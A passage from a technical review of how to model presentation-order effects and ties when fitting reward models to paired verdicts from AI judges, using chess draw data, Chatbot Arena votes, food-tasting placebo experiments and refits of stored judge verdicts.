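where z is 1 if the winner was in the first slot and −1 if it was in the second. Training fits the reward model and one number b_k per judge together, and the developer discards the b_k afterwards. *OSCAR* and *DIAL* fit terms of this kind alongside a table of scores; here the reward model's outputs replace the table. If judges also differ in sensitivity, the reward gap needs a multiplier for each judge, with one judge's multiplier set to 1 to fix the scale.

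This loss requires the slot and the judge's identity for every verdict, and it cannot use labels that have already been averaged. The order must also vary in a way that the responses do not predict. *DIAL* gives an exact condition for a table of scores. In a closed loop of comparisons, each step counts as +1 if the response being left was shown first and −1 if it was shown second. The data identify b if and only if the comparisons connect all the responses and at least one loop has a nonzero total.

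The shortest such loop is one pair judged in both orders, with a total of 2. A triangle of responses also works, even if the judge saw each pair only once, because three steps of plus or minus 1 cannot add up to zero. But if one model's answers always come first, every loop alternates between the two models and its total is zero. When each prompt has only two responses and one verdict, there are no loops. The reward model then has to use what it shares across prompts, and random order supplies the independent variation.

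Adding a term for length or formatting in the same way would not work. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) prove that if every response has its own free score, comparisons cannot separate a response's quality from the judge's preference for a fixed feature of it. Across 48 sets of real verdicts, changing the assumed preference for such a feature did not change the best achievable fit. Presentation order does not have this problem because it can change while the response stays the same. To separate quality from a preference for length, Xu, Zeng and colleagues had to present the same content in a short and a long version.

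A loss with a tie likelihood needs data that keep ties as a separate outcome, and a value for the tie parameter. With r for the reward gap, Chen and colleagues write the Rao-Kupper version as

win: −log σ(r_w − r_l − α)

tie: −log σ(r − α) − log σ(−r − α) − log(e^(2α) − 1).

In the convention used here, the Davidson version is

win: log Z(r) − r/2, with r = r_w − r_l

tie: log Z(r) − log ν,

where Z(r) = e^(r/2) + e^(−r/2) + ν. The tie rate of one half that Chen and colleagues assume for equal responses corresponds to α = 1.10 or ν = 2. A pipeline could also estimate the tie parameter from the data.

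Both losses widen the gap between two responses after a win and narrow it after a tie, but their gradients differ in size. The table shows the size of the gradient at a gap of 1, both when the response already ahead wins and when the two tie.

| Loss | Push from a win | Pull from a tie |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, tie as half a win | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Rao-Kupper, α = 1.10 | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| Davidson, ν = 2 | 0.38 | 0.12 |

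A tie counts for least in the Davidson loss, where its pull is about a third as strong as the push from a win.

A tie likelihood can remove the effect of position from swap-and-draw labels even when the slots are unknown, if it matches how the judge's errors in the two orders are related. For a judge that must pick a winner, the Davidson loss recovers 2d if the errors are independent, and the Rao-Kupper loss recovers d if they are shared. A mismatched loss can recover neither value. For example, with d = 0.5 and b = 1, fitting the Rao-Kupper model to a pair with independent errors gives 0.62.

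If the judge can return ties, the loss should model both position and ties. In Davidson's model, let u = r_first − r_second + b_k. A win for the first slot then has loss log Z(u) − u/2, a win for the second has loss log Z(u) + u/2, and a tie has loss log Z(u) − log ν, where ν may also differ between judges. The pipeline has to store each verdict separately, with its slot order, its judge and whether it was a tie. Once swap-and-draw merges two verdicts into one label, a tie that the judge returned is indistinguishable from a contradiction caused by its position effect.

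## Evidence from chess games and chatbot votes

A loss with one b per judge and one ν for ties assumes that both stay the same for every pair the judge compares. Chess is a good place to check such assumptions because one player always moves first, draws are common, and organisers have kept the results of many thousands of games between players of known strength.

### Draws between strong players

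Glickman started with 19,453 games that masters played between 1995 and 2007 in events of FIDE, the World Chess Federation. The two players' ratings never differed by more than 200 points, a difference at which the stronger player is expected to score about 76% of the points. About 39% of the games were draws. Glickman fitted a smooth curve for the log-odds of a draw against the players' average rating, with a second curve to allow for the difference between their ratings. For a given rating difference, draws became more common as the average rating rose, most clearly among the highest-rated players.

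The games came from *Chess Informant*, a bulletin whose editors may prefer exciting games to dull draws. But *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities* (Glickman, 2025) also describes chess draws as demonstrably more likely for stronger players.

David's model cannot reproduce this pattern, because its draw probability depends on the difference between the players and not on their level. Glickman therefore made both the order effect and the tie parameter depend on m, the average strength of the two players. In the notation used here,

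b = b₀ + b₁m

log ν = c₀ + c₁m

and the odds of the three outcomes are otherwise the same as David's. If b₁ and c₁ are zero, the model is David's.

The test data were 24,888 games from the US Open tournaments of 2006 to 2019. Glickman counted a player who entered in two years as two players, which gave 6,075 entries with about eight games each. Six versions of the model dropped some terms or held them constant. Glickman fitted each version twice, once with each player's prior centred on their pre-tournament rating and once with the same prior for everyone. The table gives the deviance information criterion (DIC), which adds a penalty for complexity to a measure of misfit. Lower values are better, and by convention a difference of more than 2 or 3 counts as support for the version with the lower value.

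| White's advantage | Tie parameter | DIC, ratings as priors | DIC, same prior for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varies with strength | Varies with strength | 43,821 | 53,686 |
| None | Varies with strength | 43,956 | 54,254 |
| Constant | Varies with strength | 44,086 | 54,772 |
| Varies with strength | Constant | 44,553 | 54,593 |
| Constant (David's model) | Constant | 44,658 | 54,927 |
| None | Constant | 44,713 | 54,121 |

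With ratings as priors, the full model fits better than David's by 837 points, mostly because of the tie parameter. Letting that parameter vary improves the fit by 572 to 757 points, depending on how the model treats White's advantage. Using the players' earlier ratings helps far more than any of these terms, since the full model fits almost 10,000 points worse without them.

The smaller DIC differences are hard to believe. When the tie parameter varies, adding a constant advantage for White makes the DIC worse by 130 points. An unnecessary parameter should worsen it by only about 2 points, and this one is needed, because its estimate in the full model is almost ten standard errors from zero. Letting the advantage vary then improves the DIC by 265 points, but the estimate of b₁ is only about two standard errors from zero, so the improvement should be a few points at most. The DIC's penalty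 has to account for thousands of player strengths, and errors in calculating it may have hidden the smaller effects. The parameter estimates are probably a better guide.

They leave little doubt that draws become more common with strength. The estimate of c₁ is 0.120, with a 95% interval from 0.103 to 0.138. The size of the increase is another matter. Two equal players of average strength (m = 0) draw 23.8% of their games if we ignore White's advantage. For two players with a strength of 2, ν is e^(−0.471 + 0.240), or 0.79, and the probability of a draw is ν/(2 + ν), or 28.4%. Glickman's preprint of May 2025 prints 0.489 for this case, because the worked calculation leaves the players' strength of 2 out of all three terms. The model's own equation gives 0.284. (The journal *Statistical Modelling* published Glickman's model in December 2025.)

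A strength of 2 corresponds to a rating of about 1,850, which is that of a good club player. Extending the straight line to two players rated 2,700 predicts draws in 42% of their games. The true figure for elite grandmasters is over 70%, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Breaking chess's rating stalemate* (2026). The line seems to rise too slowly at the top, and Glickman suggests replacing it with a smooth curve.

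### The size of White's advantage

Glickman estimates White's advantage for two average players at b = 0.18, with an interval from about 0.14 to 0.22. This equals about 32 rating points. White wins 54.5% of decisive games between equal players, so D is 0.09.

This is small enough that the order effect almost disappears when each player has White half the time. By the 1 − D² formula, averaging over the two colours shrinks a small gap by 0.8%. If draws count as half points, the shrinkage is about 0.5%.

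Position effects in AI judges can be much larger than White's advantage in chess. GPT-4's b on Zheng and colleagues' similar answers was about 0.9, five times White's advantage, and the same averaging would shrink a small gap by 18%. Claude Haiku 4.5's position effect in *BayesJudge* was larger still. Chess federations can alternate the colours and otherwise ignore them, but a labelling pipeline that does the same may produce labels that miss most of a small quality difference.

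It is much less certain that White's advantage grows with the players' strength. In the full model, the estimated advantage is 0.18 for average players and 0.22 for players with a strength of 2, so White's share of decisive games rises from 54.5% to 55.4%. The interval for b₁ runs from 0.000 to 0.037. Among the 11,802 decisive master games, the curve for White's chances rose slightly at the highest ratings, but Glickman called that result less conclusive than the one for draws.

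Edwards (2025) goes further in *Drawn Games and Tied Pools* and leaves order out of the analysis, arguing that this curve makes no convincing case for a significant order effect. That is a fair objection to an effect that varies with rating, but not to a constant one. The curve shows only how White's chances change with rating, and the constant effect estimated from the US Open games is well above zero.

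### What half points do to ratings at the top

Counting a draw as half a point distorts ratings more than alternating the colours does. If single games follow Davidson's model, half-point scoring shrinks a small rating gap by the share of games that two equal players draw. If they draw 24% of their games, the ratings keep 76% of the gap. This would only change the units of the ratings if every pair of players drew equally often.

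But strong players draw more. If 70% of games are draws, the ratings show only 30% of a small gap in strength. In correspondence chess, where players send each other moves and often consult computers, about 95% of games are draws, according to the Harvard Gazette. That would leave 5% of the gap, so a clearly better player at that level would be rated only slightly higher than the others. This fits Glickman's complaint that the ratings of top players barely moved.

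The International Correspondence Chess Federation commissioned a new rating system from Glickman in 2021 and adopted it two years later. Austin Lockwood, the federation's services director, told the Gazette that the system seemed to be performing well and had drawn few complaints. This is evidence that players accept the ratings, but it doesn't show that the ratings predict results better.

The same distortion could affect preference labels. A judge might declare more ties between two good answers than between two mediocre ones, perhaps because it finds no errors to separate them. If the pipeline records each tie as half a win for each answer, the reward model will learn smaller gaps among the good answers, even if the judge is equally likely to pick the better answer in both kinds of pair when it doesn't declare a tie. A tie parameter that varies with the kind of pair would prevent this,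 but swapping the order of the answers would not.

### How much a draw reveals about a gap

Edwards, who was trying to reconstruct a series of three-player chess contests held in Paris in 1821, also disputes how Davidson's model uses draws. Suppose one player beats another 48 times and loses 24 times, with no draws. The model estimates the odds as 2 to 1 in the first player's favor. If the first player instead wins 32 games, loses 8 and draws 32, the score is still 48 points to 24, counting each draw as half a point. But the estimated odds are now 4 to 1, because draws have no effect on the estimate when there is only a single pair of players. Edwards finds this undesirable, since many draws suggest that two players are close in strength.

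In Edwards's alternative, the ratio of two players' strengths equals the ratio of their expected points. Fitting the strengths and a draw parameter together under this model can rank players differently from their scores, even when every pair has played equally often. Edwards therefore estimates the strengths first, counting draws as half points, and then fits the draw parameter.

In this example the two answers differ only in their units. The second set of results gives ν = 2, which makes a game behave like two independent comparisons, with a draw when each player wins one. The odds are 2 to 1 in each comparison, so the odds of winning both rather than losing both are 4 to 1. Swap-and-draw doubles the gap in the same way for a judge with independent errors and no position effect. The choice between the two answers matters when an analyst puts results with different tie rates on one scale,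 such as verdicts from one judge that often calls ties and another that never does.

Edwards notes that data on three competitors could in principle show which scale is right. Under Davidson's model, with draws left out, the odds of A beating B multiplied by the odds of B beating C should equal the odds of A beating C. Under Edwards's alternative, the same rule should hold for ratios of points. A pipeline that stores separate verdicts on three or more responses could run this check.

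### Ties in human votes on chatbots

Voters on Chatbot Arena can also declare a draw. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked whether these draws are evidence that the two models are equally good. They used about 106,000 votes on text chat, 24,000 on search and 30,000 on images. Between 30% and 40% of the votes in each set were draws.

They went through the votes in chronological order and predicted each outcome from the current ratings before updating them. They did this with four rating systems, then repeated it without updating the ratings after draws, although the systems still had to predict draws. Skipping the draw updates raised accuracy by an average of 3.0% for Elo, the traditional chess system, 1.1% for Bradley-Terry, 0.7% for Glicko-2 and 0.5% for TrueSkill. These are relative gains. On the search votes, for example, Bradley-Terry's accuracy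 rose from 46.3% to 47.3%. Skipping the same number of updates at random did not improve accuracy.

The result is stronger evidence against treating a draw as half a win than against modelling draws. If Davidson's model is right, deleting ties does not distort the estimated gap, whereas counting them as half-wins shrinks it. TrueSkill, the only one of the four with a built-in threshold for draws, gained least from ignoring them. Tang and colleagues instead attribute Elo's large gain to its failure to track how uncertain each rating is. They did not test the Davidson or Rao-Kupper models.

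In their second experiment, they looked for the causes of draws. GPT-4.1 scored 3,000 of the text prompts from 0 to 5 for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on prompts that scored 0 for difficulty, and 1.35 times as likely on those that scored 0 for subjectivity, such as questions with one right answer. A ratio of 1.37 would raise a draw rate of 35% to about 48%. Most other scores made no significant difference, although the most subjective prompts had fewer draws. The gap between the two models' ratings had little effect, except that draws were less common among the 10% of votes with the widest gaps, with ratios between 0.89 and 0.96.

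Tang and colleagues take this as evidence that draws reflect the query and not the equality of the models. But Davidson's model also predicts a weak link between draws and rating gaps. If equal models tie 35% of the time, it predicts that models with a gap of 1, or about 174 rating points, tie 32% of the time, a ratio of 0.92. The Rao-Kupper model predicts a ratio of 0.81. If the widest gaps in the data are roughly that size, Davidson's model fits these votes fairly well, and better than the Rao-Kupper model does. However, it cannot explain the effect of the prompt with a single ν.

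If a weak chatbot and a strong one both give the right capital of France, a tie is misleading evidence about their relative strength, which a leaderboard is meant to measure. It is still a correct preference label for training, because the label compares only the two answers. Ties on easy prompts are therefore no reason to delete ties from a reward model's training data, as long as the judge called them because the answers were equally good.

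*A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* fits the Rao-Kupper and Davidson models to votes from Arena, which collected over two million votes on more than 150 chatbots in its first year. The classic models needed adaptation to suit these votes, and the framework lets the tendency to tie differ between pairs of chatbots. A single tie parameter shared by all pairs fits the Arena votes poorly, as it does Glickman's chess games.

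A pipeline could give each kind of prompt its own ν. Copying Glickman's formula, with the average reward of the two responses in place of m, would be riskier. Comparisons within a prompt determine only the difference between two rewards, so the tie rate would set their level. Frequent ties would then raise the rewards of both answers, even though two equally bad answers may tie just as often as two good ones.

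### Uncontrolled pairings and unexplained ties

The chess records and the Arena votes are both observational data. The US Open pairs players with similar results so far, so the strongest players tend to meet in the late rounds. If some of them agree to a draw to protect a prize, the model will attribute the draw to their strength. Hankin developed the model that treats the draw as a third competitor partly to study whether Soviet players had colluded by drawing with each other. On the Arena, an algorithm described in *Chatbot Arena* chooses which chatbots to compare, and voters choose their own prompts.

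Uneven pairing does not by itself bias the estimates, because the likelihood is conditional on who played whom. Bias arises when something the statistical model omits affects both the pairing and the outcome. For example, if a new chatbot is added when visitors are asking harder questions, its pairs will have fewer ties because of the questions rather than the chatbot.

The records also can't show what a tie means, because no voter judges the same two answers again with their positions swapped. Tang and colleagues' ratings have no term for which answer was on the left. A voter may choose a draw because both answers seemed good, both seemed bad, or both were too long to read, and a fitted ν does not distinguish these reasons. Its value describes the prompts and voters of one website, and there is little reason to expect the same value for an AI judge working on other prompts.

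## Tasting experiments on ties and serving order

Ties in chess records and Arena votes are hard to interpret because nobody knows in advance which competitors are equal. In a tasting experiment, a food scientist can make the options equal by pouring two cups from the same carton of juice. Because the juice is the same, tasters' answers show how readily they call a tie and whether they favour the cup they tried first.

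In the usual test, each person tries two samples and says which is better. Researchers serve each product first to half the tasters and label the cups with numeric codes instead of names. ASTM's *Standard Test Method for Paired Preference Test*, an industry standard with a 2025 edition, allows either a forced choice or a "no preference" option.

Companies that advertise a win want a single percentage, so they have to decide how to count "no preference" answers. Castura (2018), in *Historical Developments in the ASTM Guide for Sensory Claim Substantiation*, notes that ASTM's past and current guides reduce the three possible answers (A, B or no preference) to two. Many market researchers split the undecided evenly between the products, which counts a tie as half a win. The trade magazine Quirk's gives a formula that keeps all three outcomes. If shares P_A and P_B of n people prefer each product,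 and the products are equally liked, the difference between the shares has a variance of about (P_A + P_B)/n. Splitting the undecided and using the ordinary two-outcome formula assumes a variance of 1/n. If 30% of people have no preference, this makes the standard error 20% too large, and the researcher will miss some real preferences.

### Two servings of the same product

Sensory researchers call two identical samples a placebo pair. Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2003), in *Consumers Report Preferences When They Should Not*, gave such pairs to over 2,000 consumers, mostly using potato chips and written answers. When there was one "no preference" option, only about 30% of people chose it, whether it was listed first, second or third, and the other 70% reported a preference. Earlier work had reported a 40-20-40 split, with 40% preferring each sample and 20% undecided, but Jeon and colleagues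 did not always find it.

The number of ties depended on how experimenters asked the question. Offering two or three differently worded "no preference" options raised the share of undecided responses to as much as 60%. Asking people to rate each sample on a liking scale, and counting equal ratings as a tie, also produced more ties. Korean consumers chose "no preference" less often than Americans, although when there were two "no preference" options, the difference was significant only if the Koreans answered anonymously.

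Kim, Lee and colleagues (2008), in *Paired preference tests using placebo pairs and different response options*, extended the test to orange juice and chocolate chip cookies. They compared a direct preference question with a nine-point liking scale and a six-point scale that mixed liking with intent to buy. Most people again reported a preference within the placebo pair. The six-point scale produced the fewest false preferences, which Kim and colleagues attributed to its having fewer categories rather than to a change in how people judged. Similarly, when an AI judge scores responses separately on a coarse scale, some of the ties probably come from rounding.

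*Biases in paired preference tests* (Hasegawa, Ishii and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment in which 96 American and 192 Japanese subjects each judged six pairs of grapefruit juice. In three of the pairs, the two juices were identical. On those pairs, the Americans chose "no preference" 24% of the time and the Japanese 9%.

### Comparing a real pair with a placebo pair

People can state a preference between identical products, so a low tie rate for two different products is weak evidence that people can tell them apart. The natural comparison is the pattern of answers for identical products. Ennis and Ennis (2012) defined a product category's "identicality norm" as the expected share of preferences when the samples are identical. For the Americans in the juice experiment, the norm is 76% preferences, or 38% for each cup and 24% ties if neither cup has an advantage.

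Comparing the share of ties with the norm for identical products can reveal disagreement that an even split hides. Suppose 45% of Americans preferred the old recipe of a juice, 45% preferred the new one and 10% had no preference. A test for a winner would not find one, but people call far more ties when the juices are identical, which suggests that these tasters noticed the change and divided into two camps.

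But the baseline is itself an estimate. In *Paired preference data with a no-preference option*, Christensen, Ennis and colleagues (2014) showed that the test Ennis and Ennis had proposed gives too many false positives unless the baseline comes from a very large sample. To see why, suppose 100 people taste a real pair and split 50-15-35.

| Comparison | p-value |
|---|---|
| 50 against 35, ignoring ties | 0.10 |
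| All three shares against 38-24-38, treated as exact | 0.02 |
| All three shares against 38-24-38 from another 100 people | 0.15 |

The result in the middle row looks significant only because the test ignores chance variation in the baseline. When the baseline and real-pair samples are the same size, a test that makes this mistake at the 5% level gives a false positive about 22% of the time. The rate falls to 6.6% if the baseline sample is ten times larger. Christensen and colleagues compared five chi-squared tests in simulations and found two that kept to their nominal error rate at ordinary sample sizes and still had high power. One of them also lets the analyst break an overall difference into parts, much as analysis of variance does.

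### The 2-AC model

The norm is a percentage that doesn't show how a given tendency to tie would affect answers about a pair with a real difference. For that, sensory researchers use a model of the 2-alternative choice (2-AC) protocol, which has two samples and three possible answers. *Estimation of the Thurstonian model for the 2-AC protocol* (Christensen, Lee and Brockhoff, 2012) describes the model's two parameters, δ for the difference between the samples and τ for the decision rule.

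Each sample produces a sensation that varies from sip to sip with a variance of 1. The taster compares two sensations, and since the variances add, the perceived difference has a normal distribution with mean δ and variance 2. The taster answers "no preference" if the perceived difference lies between −τ and τ. With Φ for the cumulative normal distribution,

P(prefers i) = Φ((δ − τ)/√2)

P(prefers j) = Φ((−δ − τ)/√2)

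and the remaining probability goes to a tie. This is the Rao-Kupper model with normal errors in place of logistic ones. Near an even match, one unit of δ is worth about 1.13 units of log-odds.

For a placebo pair δ is zero, so P(tie) = 2Φ(τ/√2) − 1, which gives

τ = √2 × Φ⁻¹((1 + P(tie))/2).

For the Americans, Φ⁻¹(0.62) is 0.305 and τ is 0.43. For the Japanese, Φ⁻¹(0.545) is 0.113 and τ is 0.16. The table adds the two conditions from Jeon and colleagues, and the thresholds α and tie parameters ν that would give the same tie rates in the Rao-Kupper and Davidson models.

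| Identical samples | Ties | τ | α | ν |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juice, Japanese subjects | 9% | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Juice, American subjects | 24% | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Chips, one "no preference" option | 30% | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| Chips, several such options (highest rate) | 60% | 1.19 | 1.39 | 3.00 |

A comparison of two different samples determines both δ and τ. *R-companion* (2023) works through a test in which two of ten tasters prefer the first sample, six prefer the second and two have no preference. The proportion preferring the second sample gives δ − τ = 0.36, and the proportion preferring the first gives δ + τ = 1.19, so δ = 0.77 and τ = 0.42. The 95% interval for δ runs from −0.27 to 1.86, which includes zero, so ten tasters are too few to establish a preference. If δ were 1 and τ were 0.5, a test with twenty tasters at the 5% level would detect the preference 78% of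 the time.

If this model is right, deleting the two undecided tasters from the same ten answers overestimates δ. It leaves six against two, which gives a δ of 0.95, well above 0.77. Splitting them evenly gives seven against three and a δ of 0.74, which is nearly correct. Under Davidson's model, deleting them would do no harm, but splitting them would shrink the gap in log-odds to 77% of its size. The advertisers' rule of splitting ties evenly is therefore a good approximation if people tie below a threshold, but a poor one if they tie as Davidson assumed.

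Christensen, Lee and Brockhoff also show that the 2-AC model is a form of cumulative probit regression, which general statistical software can fit. An analyst can therefore add predictors and test whether two groups share the same τ. *A Thurstonian Model and Statistical Inference for the 2-Alternative Choice Test* (Bi, Lee and O'Mahony, 2015) proposes a version for tests that include both real and placebo pairs, in which the placebo answers help measure response bias.

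### Limited perception or reluctance to tie

In the model, a false preference is a mistake caused by noisy sensations. Many sensory researchers think that tasters are also partly responding to the test itself. People asked which sample they prefer may assume that the samples differ. This would explain why extra tie options changed the answers although the chips were the same.

*Paired Preference Tests with Reversed Hidden Demand Characteristics* (Xia, RiveraQuintero and colleagues, 2014) offers the best evidence for this view. Some researchers screen tasters with a placebo pair and keep only those who report no preference on it, typically 20–35% of the sample. When Xia and colleagues used unusual instructions and questions designed to reverse the pressure to choose, 80–90% of people passed. To account for that increase, τ in the 2-AC model would have to rise from about 0.5 to about 2. A change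 of wording can't have made tasters four times less sensitive, so τ must depend on the question as well as the taster.

Whether the screen justifies the data it discards depends on which explanation is right. Sung, Lee and colleagues (2011), in *Paired Preference Tests*, describe the people it removes as biased against the "no preference" option, and found that it removed fewer people when the question was about buying instead of liking. But if everyone has the same τ, the people who pass are those whose sensations happened to be close that day. Their answers on the real pair are then no better than anyone else's, and the screen discards most of the data without improving the rest. Repeating the placebo pair would help to decide between the explanations. If each American has an independent 24% chance of calling a tie on each placebo pair, about 6% will call ties on two in a row, compared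 with 24% if 24% of Americans always call ties and the rest never do.

Another proposal is to serve the placebo samples alongside the real one, so that the taster gets two identical cups and one different cup. Yoon, Kim and Lee (2020) tried this in *Confirmation of odd sample bias in triadic design preference tests*, giving 256 consumers orange juices so similar that any real preference should have been negligible. They tended to prefer the identical cups to the different one, so this design introduces a bias of its own.

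An individual's preferences may be too unstable for any single test to measure. Lam, King and colleagues (2015), in *Investigating preference and discrimination via tetradic preference testing*, gave 100 consumers three kinds of placebo-based test with drinks and chips that differed slightly in sugar or salt. Some people were consistent within one test but changed their preference in another. Lam and colleagues suggest relying on totals across many people when differences are small.

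### Which sample people favour

Hunt (1993), in *Effect of product branding, age and sex of rater*, analysed one of the largest tests of serving order. In ten American shopping malls, 8,000 people chewed one gum for 12 minutes, drank some water, waited and chewed another. Each product came first equally often. People had to say which gum they liked better, with no ties allowed, and 60.8% chose the first. The share was 63.4% when the gums were unwrapped and 58.2% when people could see the brand.

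If two gums were equally good, 60.8% would mean a position effect b of 0.44. That is more than twice White's advantage in chess and about half of GPT-4's position effect on Zheng and colleagues' similar answers. The true effect is probably larger, because some of the 18 pairs must have had a clear favourite that won in either position.

In the follow-up questions, 64.1% of those who chose a gum said the first had the better aroma, but only 53.8% said it was sweeter. Asked which gum stuck more to the teeth, 55.5% named the second. Sticking is a fault, so this fits a tendency to think better of the first gum rather than a habit of naming it. However, the overall question came first, so people may have adjusted their later answers to match it. Hunt made a similar distinction between questions that evaluate a product and questions that only describe it. A researcher could run the same check on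 an AI judge by asking which response is worse. A judge that favors the first response should then name the second more often, while a judge that tends to output "A" should still do so.

Hunt's interviewers accepted "no preference" on these follow-up questions if a chewer volunteered it, but on most of the questions only 1–3% did. People evidently report many more ties when the answer sheet offers the option.

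Older studies that Hunt reviews found stronger order effects between similar products. Mitchell (1956) served four pairs of whiskeys ranging from identical to very different, and the preference for the first grew as the pairs became more alike. A constant position effect b predicts this pattern. With b = 0.44, the first sample wins 61% of the time when the two are equal, but only 55% when the gap between them is 2 and each is served first half the time. In a further experiment, the preference for the first whiskey disappeared when people drank another sample beforehand.

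The effect does not always favor the same position. Penny, Hunt and Twyman (1972) reviewed 463 product tests and counted those in which one position led by at least two percentage points. Among the 247 food tests, the second product led in 115 and the first in 60. Among the tests of household goods and toiletries, the second led in 50 and the first in 85 (found by subtracting the food counts from the totals for all products). A two-point lead in a single test could easily be chance, but imbalances this large across so many tests could not.

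Wine tasting also shows a first-place advantage. In *Order in Choice*, Mantonakis, Rodero and colleagues (2009) told people they would taste different wines made from one grape, but poured the same wine each time. About 70% of the 32 people who had two glasses preferred the first (b = 0.85), though with so few people the true share could be from about 50% to 80%. In sequences of four or five glasses, people who knew more about wine also favoured the last. Mantonakis and colleagues explain both results with a chain of paired comparisons in which the current favourite beats each newcomer 70% of the time. The first of four wines then wins 34% of the time, the second 15%, the third 21% and the last 30%. An AI pipeline that picks the best of several responses by comparing them in sequence, always showing the current winner first, would produce the same pattern.

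Experts also show order effects. Reimão, Sabbadini and Rego (2025), in *Serial position bias among experts*, found that the judges of *The Great British Bake Off*, a television baking contest, favour the first dish in their blind tastings and show no preference for the last. In contrast, *In the real world, people prefer their last whisky* used data from real whisky tastings recorded over ten years and found that tasters favoured the last whisky in long sequences.

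Hasegawa and colleagues found no clear effect of position in their juice experiment, and no tendency to pick the cup with the higher code number. Their subjects stated roughly 740 preferences between identical juices. A bias as strong as the one in the gum experiment would have split these about 450 to 290, a difference that would be easy to detect. Hasegawa and colleagues suggest that their experimental approach may have prevented the bias, but they still recommend balancing the order and using two sets of codes.

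### Placebo pairs for AI judges

On pairs that the judge finds equal, the quality gap drops out of the Davidson model with an order term. The odds of first, second and tie become e^(b/2) : e^(−b/2) : ν, and the analyst can read off both parameters from the counts:

b = log(first / second)

ν = ties / √(first × second).

If 1,000 such pairs gave 420 verdicts for the first slot, 280 for the second and 300 ties, b would be 0.41, with a standard error of about 0.08, and ν would be 0.87. For the same counts, the Rao-Kupper model with an order term gives b = 0.31 and α = 0.63, so a position effect estimated under one model shouldn't be used in the other.

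AI judges are in some ways easier to study than people. Kim and colleagues found that whether people tasted the identical pair or the different pair first occasionally had a slight effect. Earlier pairs can't affect an AI judge that receives each pair in a separate prompt. A laboratory also usually gets only a few answers from each taster, so its norm mixes people with different habits, whereas a pipeline can collect thousands of verdicts from the one judge it plans to use.

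The analogy with tasting fails for placebo pairs, in which the same item is presented twice. Two sips of the same juice produce different sensations, but a language model can detect that two texts are identical. Most of the judges in the tests described earlier returned a tie nearly every time they compared identical texts. If all the verdicts are ties, the estimated threshold is infinite and the data contain no information about b. Such a judge might still seldom declare a tie between different texts of equal merit.

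A text placebo therefore has to differ in wording but not in quality. Two answers from the same model to the same prompt are an easy approximation. Neither is better on average, but individual pairs will differ in quality in either direction. If each pair is judged in both orders and the judge's errors are independent, the inconsistent pairs still give the position effect b, regardless of these differences. There is no similar correction for the tie parameter ν, and its estimate will usually be too low because quality differences make ties rarer unless the position effect is very strong.

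## Statistical refits of stored AI verdicts

In 2026 several research groups fitted paired-comparison models with terms for order effects to large collections of AI verdicts. Most of this work was about ranking chatbots, where each score is estimated from hundreds or thousands of verdicts. A preference label is often based on only one or two, so a correction that improves a ranking may do little for a label.

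### Position effects that look like low sensitivity

In *OSCAR*, Liu and colleagues reanalysed 65,208 verdicts that Mingyuan Xu and colleagues had released with a method for ranking chatbots. That method estimates each judge's sensitivity and gives less influence to judges with low sensitivity. Among eight of the judges, those whose choices were split more unevenly between the two answer positions had lower published sensitivities (a rank correlation of −0.98). Either judges that favour one position also tend to have low sensitivity, or the method mistakes a position effect for low sensitivity.

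*OSCAR* therefore gives each judge k a position effect as well. The log-odds that the judge picks the response in the first slot are

γ_k × (s_first − s_second) + b_k + a length term + a family term,

where s is a chatbot's score and γ_k is the judge's sensitivity. The length term covers a taste for longer responses, and the family term covers a bias for or against chatbots from the judge's own model family. Both have a separate coefficient for each judge. Ties count as half a win. The largest of the four datasets, called In-House, has 35,839 verdicts by 18 judges on 45 chatbots. UltraFeedback, MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena supply almost 10,000 verdicts each.

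The main test is whether leaving position out of the model shrinks a judge's estimated sensitivity by the predicted factor, 1 − D², when responses are close in quality. Liu and colleagues used 594 of the 990 In-House questions to estimate the chatbots' scores and each judge's position effect. They estimated the position effect only from cases where the judge had seen the same two responses in both orders. They then held these estimates fixed and used 198 other questions to estimate each judge's sensitivity with and without the position effect. Each In-House question compares a different pair of chatbots, so the second set contained only new pairs.

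| Judge | D | Sensitivity without position | Sensitivity with position | Ratio | 1 − D² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3n-E4B | 0.788 | 0.289 | 0.610 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| Llama-4-Scout | −0.711 | 0.356 | 0.672 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.357 | 0.625 | 0.713 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.357 | 0.202 | 0.235 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.257 | 1.035 | 1.067 | 0.97 | 0.93 |

For the 15 judges with usable estimates, the logarithms of the observed and predicted ratios have a correlation of 0.99, and the observed ratios are on average 3% above the prediction (95% interval from 2% below to 8% above). The first two judges in the table account for most of the spread, but the correlation without them is still about 0.93.

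Since the formula follows from the model, we should expect a close match if the model is right. More usefully, one number per judge, estimated on some questions, describes well how position affects verdicts on other questions. The test also separates two kinds of weak judge. About half of Llama-4-Scout's apparent weakness came from its preference for the second slot, whereas Qwen2.5-7B remains weak after the adjustment.

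Three judges dropped out because one or both of their estimated sensitivities were zero. All three chose the first slot almost every time (D between 0.90 and 0.94), so the formula is untested where it predicts the most shrinkage. A position term can't recover a preference that the verdicts barely contain. One verdict's information about a small quality gap is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing the first slot. This product is 1 − D² times its value for an unbiased judge, so a judge with D = 0.9 would need about five times as many verdicts as an equally sensitive judge with no position effect. Liu and colleagues reasonably conclude that low estimated sensitivity alone does not show that a judge is unreliable, but dropping such a judge may still be more practical than collecting the extra verdicts.

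Swap-and-average has the same problem. Liu and colleagues applied it to the 22,816 In-House verdicts that had a counterpart in the other order. It left Llama-4-Scout's sensitivity at 54% of the position-adjusted value and gemma-3n's at 71%. The median across judges was 93%, so the loss was small for most judges.

### Predicting verdicts on new questions

Liu and colleagues also trained several versions of the model on two thirds of the prompts and predicted the verdicts on the rest. They scored the predictions by log loss, the average negative log of the probability given to the actual verdict. Lower is better, and predicting 50% every time scores 0.693.

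| Dataset | Sensitivity only | Sensitivity and position | All bias terms, equal sensitivities | The same with Davidson ties | Full *OSCAR* model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-House | 0.6232 | 0.4818 | 0.4877 | 0.4874 | 0.4813 |
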